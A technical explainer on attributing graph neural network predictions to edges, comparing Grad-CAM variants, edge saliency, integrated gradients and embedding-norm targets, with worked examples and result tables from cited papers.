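DIG, a software library for deep learning on graphs, uses a slightly different method. Its GradCAM function computes node scores at the last layer, applies the ReLU, normalises the scores, and gives each edge the mean of its two endpoints' scores. Taking a mean instead of a sum doesn't affect the ranking, but applying the ReLU first can change it. Suppose one edge joins nodes with scores of 3 and −5, and another joins nodes with scores of 1 and 0. Without the ReLU, the sums are −2 and 1, so the second edge ranks higher. With the ReLU,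 the means are 1.5 and 0.5, so the first edge ranks higher.

An endpoint score describes two nodes, and only indirectly the connection between them. In the example above, adding the scores before the ReLU gives 6 for a–b and 2 for b–c, but it would also give 2 for a and c, which have no edge between them.

The sum is nevertheless a good edge score in some networks. Suppose a single linear layer adds up the messages, and $y$ is a weighted sum of the channels after sum pooling. The gradient for an undirected edge is then the total contribution of its two messages, one in each direction. Kasanishi and colleagues' formula gives this number multiplied by the average number of neighbours per node, so the two methods rank the edges identically.

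Grad-CAM is less suited to node classification, because averaging the gradient over the nodes discards the information about which nodes it came from. Suppose the network in the example classifies only node a, and $y$ is 3 times a's first channel minus 3 times its second. The gradient is (3, −3) at node a and zero at b and c. The channel averages are still 1 and −1, so the three nodes get the same scores as before. Node b again ties with a, although $y$ does not depend on b's final vector. A node with the same vector in a remote part of the graph would also get the same score as b.

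Kasanishi and colleagues ran tests of both kinds. In the graph task, a network had to recognise aromatic molecules, and the correct explanation was the five or six edges of the ring. In one node task, the correct explanation was a house-shaped motif attached to a random graph. For these two tests, the table gives the share of the correct edges that each method ranked at the top. For the other three, the researchers removed the top one to five edges and summarised how far the network's output fell, so a larger number is better.

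| Test | Grad-CAM | Saliency | Removing each edge in turn | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aromatic rings (graph classification) | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| House motifs (node classification) | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Cora citations (node classification) | 0.21 | 1.78 | 2.14 | 0.18 |
| Co-authorships (node classification) | 0.03 | 1.14 | 1.59 | 0.02 |
| Amazon co-purchases (node classification) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0 |

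Grad-CAM did well on the graph task but hardly better than random on all four node tasks. Kasanishi and colleagues preferred a fourth method, based on LIME, which randomly weakens edges many times and fits a linear model to the outputs. It found 99% of the ring edges, and on the last three tests it did about as well as removing each edge in turn. They suggest it did best because it accounts for interactions between edges, whereas Grad-CAM and saliency score each edge independently.

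That doesn't explain why saliency did so much better than Grad-CAM on the node tasks, but Grad-CAM's averaging over nodes probably does. The saliency score here adds up the components of the gradients with respect to the two endpoints' messages, unlike the edge gradient of the previous section. It doesn't average over nodes, so messages that cannot reach the classified node get zero. The nodes in the house dataset also have no features of their own, so all first-layer messages are identical and Grad-CAM gives every edge the same score at that layer. But nodes in the other three datasets do have features, and Grad-CAM failed there too. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the graph task used a different architecture from the node tasks.

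### Multiplying an edge's gradient by its weight

Zheng and colleagues include a method called GradCam among their comparison methods and cite Pope and colleagues for it. Their appendix, however, defines it as the gradient with respect to an edge's weight, multiplied by that weight:

$$s_{uv} = m_{uv}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial m_{uv}}.$$

This is gradient times input, with the edge weight as the input. It has no channels and no average over positions. Adding the average would not help, because the edge weights would form a single feature map. On an unweighted graph, every value in that map is 1, so every edge would get the same score.

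Gradient times weight still somewhat resembles Grad-CAM. In the formula that He and colleagues derived for linear layers, an edge's gradient is the dot product of the message with the target's gradient at the receiving node. Gradient times weight therefore weights each message by its own gradient, as *DS-GCNs* does with node features. Unlike the original Grad-CAM, neither method averages gradients. For edges, this is an advantage if the target is a single node, because an edge that cannot affect the node gets a score of zero.

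Zheng and colleagues' GradCam multiplies each edge's gradient by the edge's weight. When every weight is 1, the result is exactly the signed edge gradient. On a weighted graph, it equals the derivative with respect to a mask that multiplies the given weight. GradCam therefore adds nothing to the edge gradients of the previous section in either case.

Zheng and colleagues also test saliency, which they call SA, and report different scores for it and GradCam. This is puzzling because the two methods should give identical results if SA uses plain gradients and the graphs are unweighted. Their main text describes SA as using squared gradients, but their appendix describes it as using plain ones. Squaring could explain the difference, because it moves edges with large negative gradients from the bottom of the ranking to the top. They may also have run a different GradCam from the one they defined,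 such as an existing implementation that combines endpoint scores. They do not appear to have released code for either method, so the cause remains unknown. Under either explanation, the gap between the scores is not evidence that Grad-CAM's averaging helps or hurts on edges.

### Finding out which formula a paper used

Readers should check the formula, and preferably the code, before interpreting a "Grad-CAM" result on a graph, because the name can refer to any of the versions described above. A citation of Pope and colleagues is not enough to identify the version, as Zheng and colleagues' appendix shows.

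| Version | What it scores | Gradient averaged over nodes? | Negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | Nodes | Yes | Set to zero |
| Jaume and colleagues | Nodes, averaged over layers | Yes | Set to zero |
| *DS-GCNs*; Longa and colleagues' formula | Nodes | No | Set to zero |
| Kasanishi and colleagues | Edges, as the sum of two endpoints | Yes | Kept |
| DIG | Edges, as the mean of two endpoints | Yes | Set to zero on nodes first |
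| Zheng and colleagues' definition | Edges, as gradient times weight | No | Kept |

In their benchmark, Longa and colleagues list GradCAM as a method for nodes, and edge gradients and integrated gradients on edges as separate methods. Before evaluating the methods, they convert edge scores to node scores by averaging the scores of each node's edges. Their comparison can therefore show which method finds the right nodes, but not which ranks edges best.

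If a paper provides edge scores but no code, a reader can check for endpoint scoring on any cycle with an even number of edges, such as a benzene ring. If each edge score is the sum or mean of two node scores, the total for alternate edges must equal the total for the remaining edges, because each node in the cycle contributes once to both. Edge gradients need not satisfy this equality. The check needs the scores as the method produced them, before any threshold or other non-linear rescaling.

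## Integrated gradients for edges

An edge that matters can have a gradient of zero if the target is flat when all edges are at full weight, just as a pixel that matters can have zero saliency. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the edge gradients as the edge weights increase from zero to their full values.

### The procedure

Take an unweighted graph and a target $F$, such as a class score.

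1. Choose a baseline, usually the same graph with every edge weight at 0. The node features stay as they are.
2. Raise all the weights together from 0 to 1 in small steps, and compute every edge's gradient at each step.
3. Average each edge's gradients over the steps. Every weight rises by exactly 1, so the average is the edge's score.
4. Add up the scores and compare the total with $F$ at the full graph minus $F$ at the baseline. If they differ by more than a few percent, repeat with more steps.

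As a formula, the score of edge $e$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_e = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial m_e}\bigg|_{\text{all weights}\,=\,t}\, dt.$$

*A Graph Based Neural Network Approach to Immune Profiling of Multiplexed Tissue* (2022) uses this formula on graphs of tumour tissue and combines the scores of each node's edges to show which regions matter for the predicted tumour stage.

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, however many edges the graph has, whereas removing edges one at a time takes a forward pass per edge. StellarGraph's example uses both methods on one Cora document, with 50 steps for the integrated gradients. The document's predicted class has a probability of 0.57, and the highest-scoring link has a score of 0.15. The example describes the two sets of scores as quite consistent, but bases this on two plots, without a correlation or any other number. Its code sorts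 the links from highest to lowest score and then prints the last ten under the heading "most important", although these are the links with the most negative scores.

### How edges share the credit

Suppose a class score depends on two redundant edges:

$$f = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - m_1 - m_2).$$

With both edges present, $f = 1$ and both gradients are 0. Along the path from the baseline, $m_1 = m_2 = t$, so $f$ rises as $2t$ until $t = 1/2$ and then stays at 1. Each gradient is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, and each edge scores 0.5. These scores sum to 1, which is the change in $f$ from the edgeless graph to the full one. Removing either edge alone doesn't change $f$, because the other is enough to keep it at 1, so of the three methods only integrated gradients gives these edges nonzero scores.

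Suppose a signal reaches the classified node only if $L$ edges in a row are all present, so that $f = m_1 m_2 \cdots m_L$. At point $t$ on the path, every edge has gradient $t^{L-1}$, which averages to $1/L$ over the path.

| Signal | Edge gradient | Integrated gradients | Drop when this edge alone is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two redundant edges | 0 each | 0.5 each | 0 |
| Chain of $L$ edges | 1 each | $1/L$ each | 1 |
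| One edge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Completeness requires this division. A chain of four edges raises the score by 1 in total, so its edges cannot all score 1. But the division makes rankings misleading when a class score combines signals of different lengths. If the score is the sum of a one-edge signal and a four-edge signal, each contributing 1, the single edge scores 1 and the four chain edges score 0.25 each. Keeping only edges that score above 0.3 removes the whole chain, although cutting any one of its edges would lower the class score as much as cutting the single edge.

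Most networks mix these cases. In the earlier three-node path a – b – c, where two layers of sums give node a the value 5, integrated gradients assign 3.5 to a – b and 0.5 to b – c. These add up to 4 because node a has a value of 1 without any edges. Removing a – b lowers node a's value by 4, and removing b – c lowers it by 1. These drops add up to 5 because the signal from c to a needs both edges, so each removal counts it in full. Integrated gradients split that signal's contribution equally between the two edges. As He and colleagues point out, the methods agree when the network is a single linear layer, because the gradients are then constant along the integration path.

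### How many steps, and what the total can verify

The number of steps matters most when the gradients change quickly along the path. In the chain of four edges, the gradients grow as $t^3$. Evaluating them at the end of each step, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' formula, gives a total of 1.10 instead of 1 with 20 steps, and 1.04 with 50. Evaluating them in the middle of each step reduces the error at 20 steps to about 0.1%. The tissue study uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses the points and their weights to integrate polynomials exactly. Two points would be enough for this chain. However, such rules are less accurate for ReLU networks because these networks have kinks.

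Real graph networks can need far more steps than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found to be enough. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) computed edge scores for graph classifiers with two to five layers. They started with 100 steps, or 400 for GATv2 (a type of graph attention network), and doubled the number until the sum of the edge scores was within 5% of the true change in output on a set of eight validation graphs. Some models passed at 100 steps, while others needed 6,400. A fixed default of 50 steps is therefore risky unless one also checks the sum.

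The completeness check detects only numerical error in the total. If a bug swapped the scores of two edges, the total would still be right. Di Mauro and colleagues stress that completeness doesn't guarantee that individual scores or their order are correct. The check also can't show whether we chose the right path, since every path has its own endpoints and its own correct total.

Degree normalisation is an example. If a node has the value 3 and its two neighbours have the values 2 and 4, averaging all three gives an output of 3.

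| Where the edge weight acts | Output at the baseline | Score of the edge from 2 | Score of the edge from 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After normalisation | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Before normalisation | 3 | −0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

Both rows pass the check. With the weights applied after normalisation, the node at the baseline still divides its own value by three, as if the silent neighbours were there. With the weights applied before it, the baseline is what the network would really compute for the node without edges. (If the node did not count itself in the mean, this second version would fail, because the output at the baseline would be 0/0 and the gradients near it would grow without limit.)

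The choice affects trained networks too. Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges in both ways for 11 combinations of a dataset and an architecture that uses degree normalisation or attention. In nine of them, each ranking was better than the other at finding edges whose removal lowered the class score when the removal treated degrees or attention the same way that ranking did.

An undirected edge usually has one score per direction. Adding the two scores preserves completeness, so the scores for whole edges still sum to the correct total. Taking absolute values breaks completeness, so one should check the total first.

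### The edgeless baseline

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and represents a complete absence of signal. A graph without edges seldom meets either condition because it still has its node features. For example, a network can often predict the topic of a Cora document from its words alone. The edge scores then add up to what the citations contribute beyond the words, which may be a small or even negative part of the class score. It is sensible to explain this contribution, but the edge scores are not shares of the whole prediction.

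An edgeless graph may also be unlike anything in the network's training data. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, point out that a network trained on graphs where every node has many neighbours may become unstable on nodes with few. Setting messages to zero changes these degree statistics, so part of the difference in output between the baseline and the full graph may come from the input being unusual. Their method, GraphMask, replaces a deleted message with a learned vector instead of zero. One could use such a vector as the baseline for integrated gradients, but it would have to be learned first, and the scores would depend on how it was learned.

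Absent edges always score 0 with this baseline, so scoring them requires another. *HyperAttack* (2023) looks for connections that an attacker could add to or delete from a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join more than two nodes. It uses one baseline without the existing connections, which the path gradually adds, and another with the missing connections in place, which the path gradually removes.

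### Fractional edges

Between its endpoints, the path passes through graphs whose edges all have the same fractional strength, such as 0.3. If edges in the training data are either present or absent, no such graph occurs in training, so training does not constrain the network's outputs on these graphs, even though those outputs determine the scores.

A small network shows what can go wrong. A node u has the value 1 and receives another 1 over edge 2. It sends the sum over edge 1 to the classified node, whose score cannot exceed 1:

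$$f = \min(1,\ m_1 + m_1 m_2).$$

On real graphs, the score is 1 if edge 1 is present and 0 if it is absent, regardless of edge 2. Along the path, however, edge 2 makes the score reach its limit sooner, at $t \approx 0.62$, so integrated gradients attribute 0.19 to edge 2 and the remaining 0.81 to edge 1.

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, found the same effect in networks that detect molecular motifs. They set the weights of 14 networks by hand, so they knew exactly which atoms each network used. They scored atoms rather than edges, but the straight path raises atom features from zero just as it raises edge weights. With an output function that levels off at 1, integrated gradients ranked the motif atoms above all others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 networks, far more than any other method. Saliency did this for none of them, because the output is flat at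 real molecules.

The failures came from the integration path. In one molecule, a carbon atom outside the motif scored higher than some atoms in it, although fading only that carbon in or out never changed the output. When all the atoms were partly faded, the carbon pushed the network's internal values towards the decision threshold and so received positive gradients. For one of the motifs, such errors affected about 15% of molecules.

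Matuszek and colleagues also built two networks that make identical predictions on real molecules but differ in whether they pass redundant messages between neighbours. Integrated gradients were perfect on one network but spread credit over irrelevant atoms in the other. Sundararajan and colleagues' guarantee that networks computing the same function get the same attributions doesn't apply here, because it requires the networks to agree on every input, including the fractional ones. Both networks are artificial, so they show that such errors are possible but not how common they are in trained networks.

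Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, tried to avoid the problem by changing the path. They observed that fractional weights shrink messages, and that the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. In a linear network that passes on only what it receives, halving every weight leaves an eighth of the signal after three layers. Instead of shrinking a message $h$, they mix it with noise:

$$\sqrt{\rho}\,h + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon.$$

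Here $\varepsilon$ is a random vector with the same length as $h$, and $\rho$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the original message). The average squared length of the mixture is the same for every $\rho$. The method first learns how far it must restore each edge's messages to preserve the predicted class. It then integrates gradients from pure noise to that point, usually in 16 steps. It takes the gradients of an error measure for the restored prediction, so both the target and the path are different.

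On eight graph-classification datasets with annotated edges, Luo and colleagues' method had an area under the ROC curve (1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for a random one) of 0.76 to 0.87, compared with 0.34 to 0.85 for saliency. But they did not compare it with ordinary integrated gradients, and their method also includes a learned mask, so we can't attribute the improvement to the noise path alone.

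Another of their experiments raises a doubt about the noise itself. In a task about the number of rings in a molecule, they kept the messages on the annotated edges and zeroed the rest, and the prediction deteriorated by 0.57 on a normalised scale. When they used noise instead of zeros, it deteriorated by only 0.02. But with noise, it deteriorated by only 0.04 even when they kept randomly chosen edges instead of the annotated ones. The prediction seems to depend mostly on the size of the messages, which the noise preserves. If so, a path that starts from noise leaves little of the prediction to attribute.

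### Signals that travel over many edges

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested edge-based integrated gradients on a task where the relevant edges were known. A one-layer network was given a central node with 6 to 12 coloured edges and had to predict whether one given colour was more frequent than another. It classified every example correctly, which requires counting the edges of both colours and ignoring the rest. Integrated gradients recovered these edges with a precision of 88.3% and a recall of 93.5%. GNNExplainer had perfect precision but a recall of only 16.8%, because a single edge of the winning colour is enough to reproduce the prediction. The integrated gradients scores varied in size with the number of edges, so no single threshold separated relevant from irrelevant edges in every graph. This probably caused many of the method's errors.

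With several layers, they expected worse results. They gave each message in each layer its own weight, so as the weights rise from 0 to 1, information from far away has to pass through several partly open gates. They concluded that such information is "systematically underestimated". As evidence, they used a three-layer network that answers questions by connecting mentions of people, places and things across documents. They compared each layer's share of the attribution with the network's accuracy after they deleted all of that layer's messages. The intact network was 59.0% accurate.

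| Layer | Share of the integrated gradients | Accuracy without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 11.3% | 33.1% |
| Middle | 33.0% | 41.6% |
| Top | 55.7% | 52.0% |

The order is exactly reversed. The layer that the network could least do without received the smallest share.

The half-open gates explain only part of this. In a pure chain, every message gets $1/L$, whichever layer it is in. The bottom layer falls behind the top one when long and short routes share an edge. Suppose a neighbour sends the classified node its own value of 1 plus another 1 that it received in the layer before. The target is then $m_{\text{top}}(1 + m_{\text{bottom}})$, and integrated gradients give the top message 1.5 and the bottom message 0.5, a ratio of three to one. Removing the top message lowers the target by 2 and removing the bottom one lowers it by 1, a ratio of two to one. Integrated gradients understate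 the bottom layer here, but both methods rank the top layer first, unlike in the question-answering network.

The comparison in the table is also indirect. Accuracy counts correct answers over a whole dataset, whereas attributions divide up the score of a single answer. A network that suddenly loses its bottom layer may also fail partly because its later layers receive unfamiliar inputs. Still, the result is a good reason to check any comparison of integrated gradients across layers, or between near and distant edges, by removing some of those edges.

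### Paths that follow the graph

Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, do not integrate along a straight path, arguing that a graph is discrete and has no straight lines. Their method scores node features, not edges. It keeps every edge at full strength, which avoids fractional edges but means that integration can't produce edge scores, because the edge strengths never change.

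To explain a node $x$, the method takes as its baseline another node $b$, as many steps away from $x$ as possible. It then finds all the shortest paths from $b$ to $x$ and moves along them one node at a time. At each move, it multiplies the change in feature $j$ by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature:

$$\mathrm{GB\text{-}IG}_j(b,x) = \sum_{\gamma} \frac{1}{|\gamma|} \sum_i \big[X(\gamma_{i+1}) - X(\gamma_i)\big]_j\, \frac{\partial F(X(\gamma_i), A)}{\partial x_j}.$$

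The outer sum runs over the shortest paths $\gamma$, where $|\gamma|$ is the length of a path and $X(\gamma_i)$ contains the features of its $i$-th node. The adjacency matrix $A$ stays unchanged. In a citation network, the method starts with a distant article's words and replaces them with those of each next article on the path until it reaches the target article. If several nodes are equally distant, one is chosen using an entropy formula based on the node degrees along their paths.

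The usual completeness check doesn't apply to the formula above. Simpson and colleagues prove a path-wise version, in which the scores add up to the change in output from $b$ to $x$ multiplied by the number of shortest paths, but their proof uses a continuous integral and omits the division by $|\gamma|$. The formula above takes only one derivative per move, and neighbouring articles may differ in hundreds of words, so its total can be far from the proven one.

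They compared the method with ordinary integrated gradients on node features, which they ran with three baselines: zeros, random values, and the input plus Gaussian noise. The network was a three-layer graph convolutional network. The four synthetic datasets contained house or circle motifs, and their edges joined either similar or dissimilar nodes. Fidelity is the average drop in the prediction after setting the features of the highlighted nodes to zero. The Jaccard index is the number of nodes that are both highlighted and true, divided by the number that are either. For ordinary integrated gradients, the table gives the best result among the three baselines on each measure.

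| Dataset | Fidelity, graph-based | Fidelity, best ordinary | Jaccard, graph-based | Jaccard, best ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, similar nodes joined | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| House, dissimilar nodes joined | 0.056 | 0.034 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Circle, similar nodes joined | 0.042 | 0.019 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Circle, dissimilar nodes joined | 0.011 | −0.025 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Pubmed | 0.018 | 0.003 | – | – |
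| Cora | 0.007 | 0.008 | – | – |
| CiteSeer | 0.013 | 0.004 | – | – |

The graph-based version does better on every dataset except Cora, but all the numbers are small. Even its best Jaccard index, 0.23, means that most of the nodes in the union were false alarms or misses. It also highlighted more nodes, for instance 22% on Pubmed, compared with 7% for the Gaussian baseline. Blanking out three times as many nodes would tend to lower the prediction further even if the choice of nodes were no better. Simpson and colleagues applied a cutoff of 0.8 to all the normalised scores, so they did not compare the methods at equal numbers of nodes.

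## Replacing the class score with the embedding's norm

Zheng and colleagues wanted to compare their explanation method for graph encoders with older gradient methods, which need a class probability. Their encoders produced a graph embedding $z$ but no classes, so for the older methods they took gradients of the embedding's norm, $\lVert z \rVert$, instead. The encoder runs with every edge weight set to 1, and the backward pass computes the gradient of $\lVert z \rVert$ with respect to each edge weight, as it would for a class score.

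This almost always produces a set of edge scores. To interpret them, we need to know which changes in an embedding affect its norm.

### The gradient of the norm

The norm is $\lVert z \rVert = \sqrt{z_1^2 + \dots + z_d^2}$, and its derivative with respect to coordinate $z_k$ is $z_k / \lVert z \rVert$. By the chain rule, the gradient for edge $e$ is

$$\frac{\partial \lVert z \rVert}{\partial m_e} = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial m_e}.$$

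The first factor is the embedding scaled to length 1, and the last is a vector that describes how the embedding moves as the edge gets stronger. Their dot product is the component of that movement directly away from the origin.

For a linear class score $y = w \cdot z$, the edge gradient is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial m_e} = w \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial m_e}.$$

The two formulas differ only in the vector on the left. Training on labels determines $w$, which is the same for every graph. The norm uses the embedding's own direction, so it acts like a linear classifier whose weight vector changes from graph to graph.

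*TACENR* (2026), a method for explaining node embeddings, uses a classifier, when one is available, to weight the embedding's coordinates by the gradient of the predicted class probability. This gradient indicates how much each coordinate matters for the task. Without a classifier, this gradient is unavailable and suitable weights are harder to find. The norm simply gives the most weight to the largest coordinates.

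Consider an embedding with two coordinates that depends on two edges:

$$z = (3, 0) + m_1 (1, 0) + m_2 (0, 1).$$

Without edges, the embedding is $(3, 0)$, which could come from a node's own features. With both edges, it is $(4, 1)$ and its norm is $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.123$. The edge gradients are $4/4.123 = 0.970$ for the first edge and $1/4.123 = 0.243$ for the second. A classifier with $w = (0, 1)$ would have gradients of 0 and 1, so it would rank the edges in the opposite order. The rankings are sure to agree only if $w$ points in the same direction as $z$.

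The norm and the predicted class's score have the same gradients when the embedding is a single number and the classifier predicts one class if that number is positive and the other if it is negative. In this case, both the norm and the score equal the number's absolute value. With more coordinates, the norm still measures distance from the origin, but that need not be the distance from a boundary between classes.

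### Changes at right angles to the embedding

Any change in an embedding has a part along $z$, which we can call $a$, and a part at right angles to it, of length $b$. For small changes,

$$\lVert z + \text{change} \rVert \approx \lVert z \rVert + a + \frac{b^2}{2 \lVert z \rVert}.$$

The gradient of the norm captures only $a$, the component of the change along the embedding. A change perpendicular to the embedding, with one tenth of its length, rotates the embedding by almost 6 degrees but lengthens it by only 0.5%.

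Suppose only the first edge in the example is present, so the embedding is $(4, 0)$. The norm's gradient for the missing second edge is then exactly 0, although adding that edge would rotate the embedding by 14 degrees. When both edges are present, removing them one at a time has the following effects.

| Edge removed | New embedding | Distance moved | Angle turned | Drop in norm | Norm gradient |
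|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 1 | 4.4° | 0.961 | 0.970 |
| Second | (4, 0) | 1 | 14.0° | 0.123 | 0.243 |

Removing either edge moves the embedding the same distance, but removing the second rotates it about three times as much. Yet the norm gradient is four times as large for the first edge. For the second edge, the gradient is also about twice the actual drop in the norm, because the part of the change perpendicular to the original embedding offsets some of the lost length.

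Which column matters depends on how people use the embeddings. If they compare embeddings by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), only the angle matters, and the norm ranks these edges in the wrong order. If they look for nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, a natural measure of an edge's importance is how far the embedding moves, and by that measure these edges are equally important. *Augment to Interpret* (2023) uses this distance to test explanations of unsupervised graph embeddings. The test removes edges in order of importance and measures how far the embedding moves from its original position, so it also counts the sideways changes that the norm gradient ignores.

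Attributing each coordinate separately and then combining the results keeps the sideways changes. *MEDALLION* (2026) does this for input features, for example with integrated gradients, and sums the absolute values over the coordinates. The same procedure on edges would give both edges in the example a score of 1. It needs a backward pass for every coordinate at each integration step, so an embedding with 128 coordinates needs 128 times as many backward passes as the norm. The combined score also has no sign, and a sum of absolute values can change when the axes rotate. Taking the Euclidean length of each edge's coordinate attributions instead would avoid this change.

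### What a class score offers and the norm does not

A classifier has several outputs, so one can explain why a graph belongs to one class and not another. The contrastivity measure of Pope and colleagues compares the explanations for two classes, so it cannot be applied to the norm, which provides only one explanation per graph.

In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) make a similar criticism of targets that compare an altered input's embedding only with the original input's. Such a target cannot explain why a picture resembles pictures of dogs, or why it resembles them more than pictures of cats. The norm has the same limitation because it depends only on the embedding being explained.

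Their experiments show how much class information an explanation without a comparison can capture. They scored an image's pixels by applying integrated gradients to the cosine similarity between its altered and original embeddings. They then blurred the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and tracked the probability that a classifier on top of the embeddings gave to a class. The table shows the area under the resulting probability curve. A lower area means the blurred pixels mattered more for the class.

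| Images | Class tracked | Scored pixels first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | The image's own | 0.249 | 0.329 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | A different one | 0.079 | 0.070 |
| X-rays (MURA) | The image's own | 0.513 | 0.629 |
| X-rays (MURA) | A different one | 0.481 | 0.407 |

The scores identified pixels that mattered for the image's own class, even though the target contained no labels. For a different class, they did worse than a random order. This makes sense because blurring the evidence that an X-ray is abnormal makes it seem more likely to be normal. These results concern images and a cosine target, which depends on the embedding's direction but not its length, so they do not show that the norm would identify class evidence equally well.

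The norm also lacks the fixed scale of a probability. A fall in norm from 4.1 to 3.2 has no meaning on its own, unlike a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.6. Multiplying all embeddings by ten makes every edge score ten times larger, even though a linear classifier can make the same predictions by dividing its weights by ten. This does not affect the ranking of edges within a graph, but it makes raw scores hard to compare between encoders.

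Shifting the embeddings or rescaling one coordinate can change how the norm gradients rank the edges. Suppose we centre the embeddings in the example by subtracting $(3, 0)$ from each. The distances between embeddings stay the same, but the embedding with both edges becomes $(1, 1)$, and both edges now have a norm gradient of 0.707. If we instead multiply the second coordinate of every embedding by 5, the gradients become 0.625 and 3.904, so the second edge now ranks first. A linear classifier can compensate for either change by adjusting its weights and constant term, which leaves the edge gradients of its class scores unchanged.

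The norm is therefore a sensible target only if the position of the origin and the scale of each coordinate mean something. They do, for example, when an encoder predicts links from dot products between embeddings, because shifting all the embeddings would change its predictions.

The sign of the gradient also changes meaning. A positive gradient now marks an edge that lengthens the embedding, which may raise or lower the score of any particular class. For example, the first edge has a norm gradient of 0.970, but it lowers the score of a class with $w = (-1, 0)$. Keeping only positive scores, as Li and Saúde do for class scores, is therefore hard to justify without a reason to think that a longer embedding indicates more of some property, since an edge that shortens the embedding may matter just as much.

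### The inner product with the original embedding

Crabbé and van der Schaar derived a closely related target by starting from a classifier. They suggest computing an attribution for every class, rather than only the most probable one, and summing the attributions weighted by class probability. This would be slow with many classes, but if the attribution method is linear (the attribution of a sum of targets is the sum of their attributions), one can sum the weighted targets first and compute a single attribution.

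For an encoder, they use the coordinates of the embedding in place of the class probabilities. The target is then the inner product, or dot product, of two embeddings:

$$g(m) = z^* \cdot z(m).$$

Here $z^*$ is the embedding of the original graph, held constant, and $z(m)$ is the embedding with edge weights $m$. They call the resulting scores label-free feature importance. They justify this by arguing that coordinates usually correspond to neurons, so an inactive neuron with a value of 0 contributes nothing and a more active one contributes more. A negative coordinate also has a negative weight, so an edge that makes the coordinate more negative gets a positive contribution.

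*Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (2024) uses a similar target for images. It takes the dot product of an image's embedding with a proxy, a vector that represents a class, and treats the result like a class score. Using the input's own embedding as the proxy gives the inner-product target.

At the original graph, the edge gradient of the inner product is $z \cdot \partial z / \partial m_e$. This is the norm's gradient multiplied by $\lVert z \rVert$, and half the gradient of the squared norm. In the example, the inner product has gradients of 4 and 1, and the squared norm has gradients of 8 and 2. With plain gradients, all three targets therefore rank the edges within a graph identically. Like the norm, the inner product has zero gradient for an edge that changes the embedding only in a direction perpendicular to $z$.

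Integrated gradients do distinguish between the targets, because they also use embeddings from partly weighted graphs. The results below are for the example, with the edgeless graph as the baseline.

| Target | Value without edges | Value with both edges | Score of first edge | Score of second edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 3 | 4.123 | 0.988 | 0.135 |
| Squared norm | 9 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Inner product with $z^*$ | 12 | 17 | 4 | 1 |
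| Cosine similarity to $z^*$ | 0.970 | 1 | −0.003 | 0.033 |

The first edge scores about seven times as much as the second for the norm and the squared norm, but only four times as much for the inner product. At the start of the path the embedding is $(3, 0)$, so the second edge has no effect on the norm to first order. Its gradient grows only as the embedding turns towards the direction that edge contributes. The inner product uses the final direction, $(4, 1)$, along the whole path.

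We can state the difference exactly when the embedding is linear in the edge weights. Let $z_0$ be the embedding without edges and $v_e$ the vector that edge $e$ adds. The scores are then

$$\mathrm{IG}_e = (z_0 + z^*) \cdot v_e \ \text{ for the squared norm}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_e = z^* \cdot v_e \ \text{ for the inner product}.$$

The squared norm adds to the scores of edges that align with the edgeless embedding $z_0$. If $z_0$ comes from a node's own features, these edges reinforce what the features already indicated. If $z_0 = 0$, the squared norm and the inner product give identical scores, and the norm gives the same ranking.

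#### Completeness and rotations

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove a version of completeness for their scores. If the attribution method is linear and complete, the scores add up to the squared norm of the embedding minus a constant. For integrated gradients, the constant is the inner product of the original embedding with the baseline embedding. In the example, the constant is $(4, 1) \cdot (3, 0) = 12$, and the scores do add up to $17 - 12 = 5$.

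An easy mistake in this check is to subtract the squared norm of the baseline embedding, which gives $17 - 9 = 8$, the correct total for the squared norm but not for the inner product. The code also has to compute $z^*$ once and treat it as a constant. If it recomputes $z^*$ along with $z(m)$ at every step and differentiates both, the target becomes the squared norm. With plain gradients this only doubles every score, but with integrated gradients it changes the scores from 4 and 1 to 7 and 1.

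Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove that rotating the axes, swapping them or flipping their signs does not change the scores, because it transforms both embeddings in the same way and preserves their inner product. Scores based on the norm or squared norm also stay the same, unlike scores based on a single coordinate. Centring the embeddings or rescaling one coordinate can change the inner product, the norm and the squared norm, and therefore the scores based on them.

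#### How well the inner product has worked

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their scores on encoders for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. Replacing the highest-scoring pixels or time steps with baseline values moved the embedding much further than replacing random ones, and the first few replacements had the largest effect. Integrated gradients did best on all three encoders. In a stricter test on the digits, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from the dataset and trained a new autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Its reconstruction error rose more than when they removed random pixels.

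These experiments compare attribution methods with one another and with random choices, always using the inner product as the target. They show that the inner product is usable, but not that it is better than the norm. None of them involves edges. The distance measure also gives full weight to changes that the target counts for less. In the two-edge example, removing either edge moves the embedding by 1, but the inner product gives one edge four times the score of the other.

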